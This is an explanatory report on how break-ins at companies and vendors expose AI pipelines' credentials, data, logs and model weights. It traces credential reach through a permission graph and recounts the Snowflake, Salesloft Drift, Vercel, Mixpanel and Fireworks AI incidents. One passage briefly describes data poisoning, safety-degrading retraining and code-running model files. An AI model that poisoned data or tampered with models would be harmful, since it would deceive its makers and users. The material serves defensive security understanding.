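# How corporate data breaches expose AI training and deployment pipelines

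## What an AI pipeline stores and how a corporate break-in reaches it

In a data breach, someone gets into an organisation's computer systems without permission and reads, copies or changes what is there. Companies that build AI suffer breaches in much the same way as banks and retailers, because they keep their data and models on the same kinds of infrastructure: rented cloud storage, data warehouses, servers that build and release software, and the systems of outside vendors. An AI pipeline is the chain of systems that collects data, trains and evaluates a model, and serves it to users. Breaking into one takes no knowledge of machine learning. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, notes that for models that run alongside brain implants, attacks on the systems that deploy, monitor and retrain them use the same routes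 as attacks on any other cloud application.

The parts of an AI pipeline use credentials to connect to one another. A credential is anything that proves identity to a computer system, such as a password, key or token. Both people and programs have credentials, and the ones software uses are called secrets. A secret has to be stored where the software can read it, which can be a configuration file, a storage service made for secrets, or an environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts). An intruder who can read that location can read the secret too.

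### The stages of the pipeline

In the first stage, data collection, a company stores text, images or code that it has downloaded, bought, or drawn from its customers' use of its products. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of American government advice, notes that AI systems rely heavily on large external datasets, some of them crowdsourced. People, many of whom work for contracting firms, then label the material by marking the right answer to a question or rating a model's replies. The credentials at this stage are keys to the source databases and accounts for the labellers, who may log in from computers that the AI company does not manage.

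The material then goes into a bucket, which is a container for files in a cloud provider's storage service, or a data warehouse, which is a database for analysis into which a company copies records from its other systems. Many people and programs have a legitimate reason to read both, including analysts with logins, training jobs with their own accounts, and vendors with a key issued for a single project.

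Training happens on a cluster, a large group of machines working on one job. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the company's cluster as of June 2024. OpenAI rented it from Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran it with Kubernetes, a program that distributes work across machines. The cluster held unreleased models and "algorithmic secrets," OpenAI's term for its training methods. Researchers' accounts had access to it, as did the service accounts of programs running there. The build servers, which test and install changes to the cluster's own software, also had secret keys, so OpenAI restricted who could start jobs on them. Anyone who can start a job on a build server may be able to use it to extract the keys.

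Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that a model has learned. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy of the files has the model without the cost of training it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that the weights must be online both for users to send requests to the model and in the research environment for further training, so a company cannot simply keep them offline. At least two groups of credentials therefore give access to them. In 2024, OpenAI required several people to approve access to the storage that held weights, and that access expired after a set time.

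Evaluation jobs run test questions through a model and score the answers. They hold the test sets, the model's outputs and the keys to every model under test, and those models often belong to other companies. An evaluation platform with many customers therefore stores many of their keys. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, hackers got into one of the Amazon cloud accounts of Braintrust, an evaluation platform, and Braintrust urged customers to replace the keys they had stored with it.

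Users interact with an AI pipeline at the serving stage. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent, describes the parts of this stage as inference servers, which run the model, and gateways, which put many model providers behind a single address. A gateway needs a key for each provider behind it. Even one product can rely on many outside companies. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) went through the supplier list published by the AI coding tool Cursor and found three cloud companies, the inference provider Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies, four more companies whose models Cursor called, and a hosted database for its index of customers' code. Each of those connections needs at least one credential.

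The last stage is the log, which holds traces, the stored records of what a user and an AI system said and did in a session. A trace can contain prompts, source code, uploaded documents, tool output and whatever users paste in, including passwords and keys. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) advises affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had typed into its AI feature, because chat transcripts held at Fireworks had been exposed. Software can strip secrets from traces, but it has gaps. IBM's *Security Bulletin* describes one in LangSmith, a widely used tracing service. Its setting for hiding a model's output did not cover output that arrived in pieces, so the raw text of every piece stayed in the trace.

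Developers also train on traces, so traces return to the start of the pipeline. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* mentions stored traces that the company was permitted to train on, from users who had not switched on its Privacy Mode. A secret pasted into a chat can therefore end up in a bucket of training data, where nobody would think to look for it.

Machine-learning security researchers have been slow to recognize how widely credentials are spread. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) maps attackers' tactics onto the phases of machine learning and links credential theft only to data collection. That is hard to reconcile with Braintrust, where the keys were at the evaluation stage, or with Notion's transcripts, which came from serving. The mapping probably depends more on what researchers have studied than on where the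 keys are.

### Kinds of credential and how thieves get them

A password is the most familiar kind of credential. Thieves guess it, trick its owner into typing it on a fake page, or try one that leaked from another site. They also use infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and login sessions from a computer.

After a successful login, a website creates a session so that the user doesn't have to type the password again on every page. The browser stores a token for the session and sends it with each request. Infostealers take these tokens along with the passwords.

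An API key is a string that lets a program use a service, which usually bills the key's owner. Keys leak from source code, configuration files, logs and developers' computers. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Cursor AI Coding Environment Expose Developers to Code Execution* (2026) records flaws that let attackers run code on developers' computers and access the API keys and session tokens there. Some of the flaws had not been fixed as of April 2026.

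An OAuth token lets one application act in another on a user's behalf without the password, as when a scheduling assistant reads someone's calendar. The application stores the token, so a thief can steal it by breaking into the application, without attacking the user. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026) reports an analysis by the security company Trend Micro of a breach that began with infostealer malware at Context.ai, which makes an AI productivity tool. The intruders found customers' OAuth tokens in Context.ai's cloud account. They used one to enter the Google account of an employee at Vercel, a web-hosting company, and from there got into Vercel's systems.

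A cloud service account is an identity for a program. Its credential may be a key file that somebody downloaded years ago and left on a disk, or a token that the cloud provider supplies to the machine where the program runs. Attackers get the credential by finding the file or taking over the machine.

Short-lived credentials, the last kind on this list, expire after minutes or hours. Some systems also check which program is requesting the credential. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one, SPIRE, which issues a credential only after examining the requesting process, including its user ID and a fingerprint of the software package it came from. Another program on the same machine therefore can't get the credential just by requesting it. But a thief who controls a program that passes these checks can still use the credentials it receives until they expire.

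Many companies respond to credential theft with multi-factor login, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code from a phone. This stops a thief who has only the password. It doesn't stop one who has stolen a session token, because the check happens only at login, and after that the server accepts the token alone. Most such tokens are bearer tokens. The internet standard for them, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), states that anyone who possesses one can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key, so a stolen copy works as well as the original.

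Multi-factor checks do not protect API keys and service accounts, because they assume a person who can respond, and software logs in without one. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) lists this among the weak points of machine identities. A company can therefore require multi-factor login of every employee and leave its programs' keys as exposed as before. The damage from a stolen token depends on how soon it expires, how fast the company can cancel it, and whether it works from an unfamiliar network. In December 2025, the American standards agency NIST issued a draft report, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). It warns of serious continuing risk from the way organisations protect, validate and revoke tokens, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud, federal systems*.

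### How far one credential reaches

The damage from losing a single key depends on what it gives access to and what other keys are stored there.

We can define a credential's reach exactly with a graph in which every credential and every system is a node. An arrow runs from a credential to each system it opens, and from a system to each credential it contains in readable form. A credential's reach is the set of all nodes that someone can get to by starting from it and following the arrows.

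Suppose a company runs a chatbot and has hired a vendor to measure the quality of its answers. The company keeps its session logs in a storage bucket, which the vendor can read with a read-only key and one of the company's analysts reads through an ordinary login session. Some months ago, an engineer pasted a deployment key into the chatbot while asking for help with an error, and that key is still unredacted in one log file. The deployment key gives access to the release server, the production system that puts new versions of the chatbot live. That server stores the credential for a service account that can access both the weight store and the customer database.

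That makes eight nodes: the vendor's key, the analyst's session, the log bucket, the deployment key, the release server, the service account, the weight store and the customer database. The vendor's key reaches production in three steps: it opens the bucket, the bucket contains the deployment key, and the deployment key opens the release server. Two more steps lead to the weights. The vendor is authorized to read only one bucket, but its key reaches six nodes, all except the key itself and the analyst's session. Making the key read-only did not prevent this, because the first two steps required only reading.

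The company can now ask which single arrow it should remove.

| Arrow removed | Reach of vendor's key | Reach of analyst's session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Vendor's key opens log bucket | 0 | 6 |
| Analyst's session opens log bucket | 6 | 0 |
| Log bucket contains deployment key | 1 | 1 |
| Deployment key opens release server | 2 | 2 |
| Release server contains service account | 3 | 3 |
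| Service account opens weight store | 5 | 5 |
| Service account opens customer database | 5 | 5 |

Cutting off the vendor brings the vendor's number to zero, but it leaves the analyst's session as dangerous as before and ends work that the company is paying for. Removing the deployment key from the log file lowers the sum of the two numbers from twelve to two, more than any other cut, and nobody loses anything they need. This helps only if it happens before a thief copies the log. After that, the company has to cancel the key itself. The next row of the table shows that case, and one of the two nodes left there is the key, which no longer works.

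Cursor reported a breach that followed this pattern in November 2026. A key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a read-only bucket of traces, and a few of those traces contained unredacted credentials that gave access to other tools the company used.

Similar definitions appear in the research literature. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how AI agents receive and use permissions, cites work that measures the scope of an attack as all the resources a subject can access in a permission graph. *ATAG* (2025), a method for assessing threats to multi-agent AI applications, defines an attack path as a series of steps in which each step's goal is the precondition of the next. A graph of permissions alone would omit the worst arrow in the example, because the vendor had no permission to use the deployment key, only to read a file that contained it.

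Companies seldom have the complete graph. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests AI agents on investigations of cloud accounts, notes that even the permissions aren't recorded in one place. Some are attached to the identity and others to the resource, conditions modify both, and someone has to work out the combined result. The paper adds that underestimating what an intruder can reach is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate pushes the most important asset down the list of things to fix. The graph can also overstate an intruder's reach, because it treats every arrow as certain. A key in a log may have expired, or the intruder may never find it among millions of lines.

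### Theft, alteration and stolen computing

An intruder can do only what their credential permits. Read access is enough to steal data or model weights. The owner still has the original, so nothing appears to be missing, and no one can take the copy back.

An intruder needs write access to alter what a pipeline stores. With it, they can change training data so that a model learns something its makers did not intend (data poisoning), replace a software package, or swap the model. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* describes another possible attack, corrupting a retraining loop so that a model's safety degrades gradually, which would be harder to spot than a sudden failure. Model files can also be modified to run code on the computer of whoever loads them, so a swapped model can lead to a break-in at another company that loads it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine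 Learning Models* (2025) examined such files and found vulnerabilities in the protections of two popular services, the "safe mode" of the Keras software library and the scanner at the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The third harm is the theft of computing power at the victim's expense. Security researchers call it LLMjacking when the thief uses that power to run language models. The thief needs only a working API key, or a server that doesn't require one, and can do this without access to the victim's data or files. Yang and colleagues note that an inference server without a login exposes its owner to all three harms, since a stranger can use its processors, copy its models or poison them.

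Evidence that an intruder accessed data does not show that they also tampered with models. After an intrusion in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to internal datasets and service credentials but no sign of tampering with its public models. However, an intruder may be able to do more harm as they move along the path. In the invented company, the vendor's key only lets an intruder steal logs, but the deployment key, two steps further on, lets them replace the chatbot.

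## Case reports of stolen logins and app tokens at companies' data platforms

In the invented company, the thief could start with an analyst's login or a vendor's key. Thieves have used both against real companies. The thefts using logins came first and targeted a series of customers of Snowflake, an American company that rents out data warehouses.

### Old passwords and the Snowflake thefts of 2024

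Each Snowflake customer has its own separate area, called an instance, and controls who may log in to it. In the spring of 2024, a group of thieves logged in to customers' instances with real usernames and passwords and copied the data. They then tried to extort money from many of the victims and offered the data for sale on criminal forums. Cybersecurity Dive puts the number of instances they hit at more than 100. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, calls the group UNC5537. (Google uses UNC, for "uncategorized", to label groups it has not identified.)

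According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), most of the passwords came from infostealers on the work or personal computers of the customers' employees and contractors. In several cases, the infected computer belonged to a contractor who also used it for games and pirated software. The oldest password in the campaign came from an infection in November 2020 and still worked more than three years later.

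That delay makes sense given how criminals trade these passwords. Infostealers infect whatever computers they can, and the people who run them sell or give away the stolen data in large bundles. A buyer can search a bundle for logins to a particular service, so someone who wants to get into data warehouses can use logins that others have already stolen instead of infecting computers themselves. Contractors' computers are more useful to these buyers because a single computer may hold logins for several companies.

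TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024) reports Mandiant's June 2024 figures. Mandiant and Snowflake had notified about 165 organisations the thieves might have reached. At least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had previously leaked credentials. Passwords for the other accounts may also have leaked without investigators finding the copies, so the figure is not evidence of a different way in. In every one of these breaches that Mandiant was hired to investigate, the cause was an exposed credential.

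Mandiant found that the affected Snowflake instances did not require multi-factor login. Many of the passwords had not been changed for up to four years, and the customers had not set up allow lists, which restrict logins to network addresses the company trusts. The thieves had a custom tool, but Mandiant did not consider their methods especially new or sophisticated. Snowflake maintained that no flaw in its product was to blame. That seems right, but Snowflake had also let its customers protect a whole data warehouse with just a password.

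Snowflake took more than two years to withdraw password-only logins. It made multi-factor login the default for new accounts from October 2024 and promised to block password-only logins for everyone by November 2025, but then postponed the deadline. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* schedules the last stage for August to October 2026. Until that stage reached their account, many existing users could still connect from outside analysis tools with only a password, although Snowflake's own web interface had required a second factor since the winter. The final rule is stricter for programs than for people, because programs may no longer use passwords at all. This stricter rule covers the jobs that load and export training data in AI pipelines.

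Trial accounts can still use password-only logins, and so can reader accounts, which companies use to share data with outsiders. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) describes a tool that lets customers extend their deadlines. Keboola, which operates Snowflake accounts for its own customers, said in its notice *Action Required* that the change would start there on 7 September 2026 and that other accounts would follow different dates. Snowflake declined to tell Cybersecurity Dive how many customers used multi-factor login when it announced the policy, so it is hard to judge how many warehouses stayed exposed in the meantime.

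The confirmed loss is a large volume of customer data. Mandiant mentions no training sets, model weights or keys to AI services. Some of the copied tables may well have been training data, since companies train models on records from their warehouses, but this is an inference. Some of the stolen logins presumably had permission to change records, but Mandiant describes only theft and extortion.

### App tokens and the Salesloft Drift thefts of 2025

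In August 2025, another group stole data from hundreds of companies without using any of their passwords. It got in through Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift belongs to Salesloft, a sales-software company. Many companies that used Drift had connected it to Salesforce, an online service for keeping customer records, including sales contacts and support requests.

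The connection uses OAuth tokens. A customer's administrator approves it once, and Salesforce then issues Drift an access token, which Drift sends with each request for records. Salesforce also issues a refresh token, which Drift can exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. Drift therefore had to store valid tokens for every customer that had connected it. Anyone who copied those tokens could send Salesforce the same requests as Drift for all those customers, without a password or second factor.

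Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company's account of how the thieves got the tokens. Between March and June 2025, they had access to Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service that stores source code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows (automated jobs that run inside GitHub). They later got into Drift's Amazon cloud account and took the customers' tokens from it.

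According to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the group, which Google calls UNC6395, then used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce records from 8 August to at least 18 August. The group counted each company's accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases before downloading them, then searched the data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues concluded that the main purpose of the operation was to collect credentials.

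Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because customers reporting a problem often paste in the configuration file or error log that shows it, without removing the keys. A plain text search will find many of these keys, since Amazon's long-term keys have identifiers that start with the same four letters and a Snowflake login usually appears near a Snowflake web address. Like the deployment key in the invented company's log, the pasted keys were stored where an outside vendor could read them.

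Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, gives the most detailed account from a victim. It used Drift to let visitors to its website get in touch. The intruders first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce instance late on 12 August. Over the next few days they listed the types of record it held, studied how Cloudflare's staff handled support cases and looked up the limits on how much data a program could request. On 17 August they returned from a different network address and bulk-exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

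The export took three minutes, which is too short for anyone to notice and stop it. Cloudflare's best chance of catching the intruders was probably during the five days before, when they were using a chatbot's account to run queries that the chatbot didn't need.

Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted in. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The text probably contained other credentials too, because Cloudflare built its search to find its own secrets. The search could have missed a cloud key or database password that a customer had pasted in with an error log, and Cloudflare could not have checked whether anyone had used it. Cloudflare told customers to treat anything they had shared in a support case as compromised.

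Cloudflare also reports that on 9 August, three days before the thieves entered its Salesforce instance, they tried to check whether a Cloudflare customer's token worked, using TruffleHog, a program that finds secrets in text. The token was not valid. Cloudflare doesn't know where it came from, but suggests that the thieves may have found it in another Drift customer's data.

Austin Larsen of Google told CyberScoop that the thefts potentially affected more than 700 organisations. How much each could lose depended on what it had connected to Drift. The security company Sophos used the chatbot without a direct link to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to customer data, according to its *Salesloft Drift security incident* (2025). Secureworks, covered by the same notice, had shut down its copy of Drift and all the connections in April. Ending a contract may not protect a company if the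 tokens stay valid. Mandiant told CyberScoop that one victim might have been a former Drift customer, though it had not confirmed this.

The tokens also worked at services other than Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues added to their report on 28 August that the thieves had used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, the company version of Google's email and documents. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that Google said the thieves had stolen tokens for a longer list of services, including Amazon's storage service, Microsoft's cloud and OpenAI.

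That list is the closest link between the Drift thefts and AI pipelines. Larsen and colleagues do not name OpenAI, but they advise customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A Google Cloud spokesperson confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the stolen data contained victims' secrets (*At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm*, 2025). With an OpenAI token, a thief might be able to run models at the owner's expense, and a storage token might open a bucket of training data. Neither Google nor Cloudflare reports that this happened.

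### An AI tool's tokens and the Vercel break-in of 2026

Thieves kept stealing tokens from software vendors after the Drift thefts, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026). In April 2026, one of these thefts let intruders into the web-hosting company Vercel through the AI tool vendor Context.ai.

The Vercel breach began with an infostealer, as the Snowflake thefts had. Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026) traces the infection to February 2026, when a Context.ai employee downloaded programs for cheating at the online game Roblox. In March, Context.ai noticed an intruder in its Amazon cloud account and blocked them, but did not realise then that its customers' OAuth tokens had been stolen. Those tokens still worked from elsewhere, so blocking the intruder did little to protect the customers.

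One of the customers was a Vercel employee who had connected Context.ai's tool to a work Google account by approving a list of permissions (an OAuth grant). According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the intruder used the access from Context.ai to take over the employee's Google account, and used that to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the intruder moved into one of Vercel's internal environments and listed and decrypted customers' environment variables.

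Vercel customers can mark an environment variable as sensitive when they add it, and Vercel then stores it so that nobody can read the value back. The intruder read variables without this mark. Vercel calls them "non-sensitive," which could easily mislead customers, because the term describes how Vercel stores a variable, not what it contains. Even a database password is "non-sensitive" if its owner never ticked the box. Vercel told customers to treat the API keys, tokens, database credentials and signing keys in these variables as potentially exposed, and to replace them first.

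The unmarked variables were also encrypted, but this did not protect them. Encryption in storage stops someone who steals a disk or copies a file. The intruder was inside a system that could decrypt the variables as part of its normal operation, so they could use it to decrypt them.

Vercel confirmed the theft of environment variables from what it called a limited subset of customers. Applications that call language models usually keep their API keys in environment variables, so some of the stolen variables probably held keys to AI services. Vercel has not said whether any did, and it does not mention training data, models or prompts in its bulletin.

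There is better evidence that the intruder altered nothing that Vercel publishes. Vercel releases software packages through npm, the main public collection of JavaScript code, and other companies build them into their products, so a tampered package could have spread the break-in to all of them. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security company Socket, and they found no tampering. This is more convincing than a company's assurance about its own systems, because outside parties took part in the check and anyone else can examine the public packages.

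Vercel was probably not the only company affected. According to its bulletin, the compromise of Context.ai's Google app may have affected hundreds of users at many organisations. Vercel published the app's identifier so that other companies could check whether their employees had approved it. Many companies would have needed to check, because employees can often approve such apps on their own unless the company limits the access apps can request.

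### A vendor that held no keys

OpenAI lost much less in the November 2025 breach of its vendor Mixpanel, which measures how people use websites. OpenAI had used Mixpanel on the site where developers manage their access to its models. An intruder got into part of Mixpanel's systems and exported a file about OpenAI's users.

According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the file may have contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and account and organisation IDs. It contained no chats, prompts, outputs, passwords, API keys or session tokens. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel but did not advise anyone to change passwords or keys.

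The outcome differed because of what OpenAI had given Mixpanel. Drift had to read its customers' records, so it needed tokens that opened them. Mixpanel only received data that OpenAI's website sent to it. Nothing in the stolen file could open an OpenAI system, so the graph has no arrow from that file to anything else. OpenAI did not need to detect the intruder or react quickly to protect its keys, because Mixpanel never had them.

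The file could still help a thief because it lists people with OpenAI developer accounts, along with details that would make a fake message from OpenAI believable. OpenAI warned users about such messages and reminded them that it never asks for API keys by email or chat. A developer who fell for one could give away a key that the break-in had not exposed. OpenAI reported no such case, so the confirmed loss is profile and analytics data, and any danger to keys or models is indirect.

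### What victims' accounts leave out

Most of what is known about these thefts comes from the companies that suffered them or from investigators they hired. The companies know the most about what happened, but they are writing for customers who may leave and, in some cases, sue. Their reports tend to be accurate about what they want customers to do next, but less complete about how the intruder got in and how many people were affected.

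CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that Salesloft named GitHub as the starting point but had not explained how the thieves got into the GitHub account, how they moved from there to Drift's Amazon account, or why the tokens were in that account. These details would be the most useful to other companies trying to avoid a similar breach. Salesloft did publish a list of improvements, which includes better logging, shorter login sessions and narrower privileges. These may correspond to earlier weaknesses, but that is a guess.

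OpenAI's notice about Mixpanel has a similar gap. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that the intruder got in with a phishing text message. The notice omits this, perhaps because the phishing concerned another company's staff. Vercel's bulletin does not explain how the intruder got from an OAuth token to control of the employee's whole Google account. These tokens normally give access only to particular things, such as a calendar or a mailbox. Without knowing which permissions the employee had approved, other companies can't tell which of their own apps carry the same risk.

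Early accounts also tend to understate the damage. When Salesloft first announced a security issue on 20 August 2025, it asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security points out, did not mention the stolen tokens. It then said that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, which Google contradicted on 28 August. Vercel found more compromised accounts after its first announcement. OpenAI first described the people affected as users of its API, then added some ChatGPT users more than three weeks later. Companies should probably expect the reported damage to grow after a supplier's first notice.

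A late disclosure has the same effect as an omitted one until it arrives. The thieves copied Cloudflare's support cases on 17 August. Salesloft cancelled the stolen tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare learned that it was a victim only on 23 August, and its customers heard on 2 September. For sixteen days, the thieves could search the cases for keys, while customers who had pasted keys into them had no particular reason to replace them.

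Many victims publish nothing. By September 2025, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact from the Drift thefts, while Google put the number potentially affected at more than 700. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing important, so the gap doesn't show how many companies concealed a loss. But the companies that confirmed an impact are unlikely to be typical. Several are security companies, including Cloudflare, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium (Help Net Security, *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*). Such companies keep good logs and employ people who can read them. A retailer that lost the same data might not have been able to produce a minute-by-minute timeline like Cloudflare's.

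Companies also often leave out numbers. Vercel closed its case on 16 October 2026 without saying how many customers it had notified, and OpenAI gave no count of users in its notice.

Outside investigators can fill some of these gaps, but they are less independent than they look. Mandiant worked on the Snowflake, Salesloft and Vercel cases, and in the Salesloft case its client decided what to release. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, said of that breach's cause, "it'll be up to them to publish that." Analysts with no access to the victim's systems have to work from public statements, and they sometimes get things wrong. Trend Micro first dated the start of the Vercel intrusion to around June 2024, then revised its analysis to say about February 2026, which cut the intrusion's estimated length from nearly two years to about two months.

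Claims by the supposed thieves are even less reliable. A Telegram channel repeatedly took credit for the Drift thefts without offering proof, and Larsen told Krebs that the people behind it seemed to know only what the press had reported. In the Vercel case, Securonix records a forum post that offered stolen data for sale under the name of a well-known criminal group. Such a post is weak evidence of what data the seller has.

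None of these companies set out to determine whether AI systems were affected. They sorted the stolen data into contact details, credentials and support messages, because customers can use those categories to decide what to do. A breach notice would list a customer table as customer data even if the table had been copied into a training set a month earlier. These reports hardly mention training data, but that is weak evidence that none was taken. Stolen credentials are even harder to trace, because the company that lost a key often can't see what the key gave access to. Cloudflare could establish which fields of its support cases had been copied, but only the customer who wrote a case would know whether the key pasted into it belonged to a test server or to the bucket that held their training data.

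## Case reports of break-ins at AI service providers

After a break-in, an AI service provider has to ask whether the stolen data fed an AI system, because customers send it prompts, training data and keys to run AI for them. Companies that lost data through Snowflake or Drift had little reason to ask this. Fireworks AI, an inference provider in San Mateo, California, suffered two break-ins in October 2026 that exposed customers' keys, datasets and parts of models. Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced a loss of their own to Fireworks.

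### The two break-ins at Fireworks

Fireworks runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, for more than 10,000 customers. It also trains models on customers' data and evaluates them. On 6 October, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. According to David's *Fireworks AI Breach* (2026), a security engineer's reconstruction from the companies' notices, the intruder used the credentials to access environment variables for some customers' evaluation jobs. Some of these variables held secrets, such as API keys, that the customers had stored with Fireworks.

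The customer saves such a key once, and the platform gives it to each job as the job starts. Anyone with an internal credential that can inspect jobs across accounts may be able to read many customers' keys without breaking into any of those customers' own systems.

When Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, it had no evidence that the intruder had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or inference traffic (the requests users send to a model and the replies).

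The second break-in began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October, and the next day an intruder went through it to reach the machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Fireworks, like its customers, depended on a supplier to protect its data, and many of those customers had probably never heard of the cloud provider.

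杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, adds that Fireworks detected this intrusion on the day it happened and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, reports that the intrusion still led to the theft of tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, though that figure comes from one unnamed person.

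On 9 November, Fireworks published an update that disclosed much more than the first bulletin. It had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information. According to 杨, this included addresses, invoices, account balances, records of how customers had spent their computing credits, and the names and descriptions of items in their accounts. Fireworks does not store payment card numbers. For a limited set of accounts, the intruder had also reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models.

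Fireworks first reported "no evidence" of access to datasets, then confirmed a month later that an intruder had accessed some. Both statements may have been accurate when Fireworks made them, since investigators usually find the misused credential first and need longer to work out everything the intruder opened with it.

Press accounts of the update differ on what each break-in exposed. Claims Journal attributes the loss of datasets and models to the first break-in, while 杨 lists the stolen data for both together. The difference matters to a customer that sent Fireworks its data in mid-October, because if Fireworks had shut out the first intruder by then, only the second break-in could have exposed that data.

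The loss of model weights is the most specific to AI and the hardest to assess. "Incomplete" could mean that training had not finished or that the intruder obtained only some of the files. A half-trained model may still be useful to a thief, but a model with missing files may not run at all. Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, so many of its customers' models probably began as files that anyone can download. The valuable part would be whatever training on the customer's own data had added.

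Neither Greig nor Claims Journal mentions any change to a customer's data or models. But the intruder ran programs on the development machines, which takes more than read access. Tampering on those machines is therefore possible, and ruling it out would take a separate check.

Fireworks found no impact on its Inference, Training SDK and Nexus products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). By default, these products keep no prompts or outputs. The finding is Fireworks' own, but it fits what the three customers reported. The customers lost stored data, and Cursor found that its active requests to models had not been exposed.

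The repairs support the same conclusion. 杨 reports that Fireworks temporarily switched off batch inference, which processes a large file of requests in one go, and customers' ability to upload and download their own training datasets. Both features rely on files that stay on a server for a while. Fireworks kept Training SDK running and moved training jobs from another product, Fireworks Lab, to an isolated environment with extra network and storage protection.

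### Driver's licences at Uber

Uber had given Fireworks access to images of driver's licences and text extracted from them, including names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers. People who sign up to drive for Uber upload a licence to prove their identity. Companies need examples like these, which pair an image with the correct text, to train or test models that read documents. That may be why Fireworks had access to both, but this is an inference.

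The data sat in a cloud storage environment that, according to David, Uber had built for Fireworks. On 7 October, an intruder used Fireworks' credentials to get in. Uber had alerts to detect unauthorised access, but none went off. According to a court complaint described in Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), Uber's explanation was that Fireworks had validated the credentials and the data moved along routes that Fireworks permitted.

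An alert for unauthorised access works only if some system can tell that the access is unauthorised, and Uber had left that decision to Fireworks. When the intruder presented a valid Fireworks credential, the activity appeared in Uber's monitoring as a supplier reading files it was allowed to read. An alert for unusual behaviour, such as a large download or a connection from an unfamiliar network, might have worked better. It could still have failed if the intruder was working from inside Fireworks' own systems, or if Fireworks regularly read the files in bulk.

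Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and began to contain it on 6 October, but the intruder read Uber's data on 7 October. Either Fireworks had not yet cancelled the credentials that opened Uber's storage, or the intruder had others. One of the later repairs 杨 lists was meant to stop intruders from creating new credentials. If this intruder could create them, cancelling the stolen ones would not have been enough.

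Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections to the company. A warning on the first day might have prevented the theft. Fireworks may not have known by then which customers were at risk, and warning all of them could have led many to cut off a service their products depended on, though Uber was evidently willing to do so once it knew.

Uber established on 13 October that the intruder had reached personal information, and notified drivers and state authorities four weeks later, on 10 November. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) cites the notice to Iowa's attorney general for the date of the theft and reports that 149,346 people were affected, including 2,999 in Iowa. The national total appears in a notice to Oregon's attorney general, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole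 Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). A few days earlier, Bot Mutiny had counted only about 7,870 people because it had figures from three states.

This loss is harder to repair than the loss of a key, which a company can cancel in minutes. Drivers can't replace their dates of birth, and an image of a licence may help a thief pass online identity checks for years. Uber offered the drivers credit monitoring and said it had found no misuse by 10 November. That is weak reassurance, since only a month had passed and victims of identity fraud often can't tell which breach the thief's information came from.

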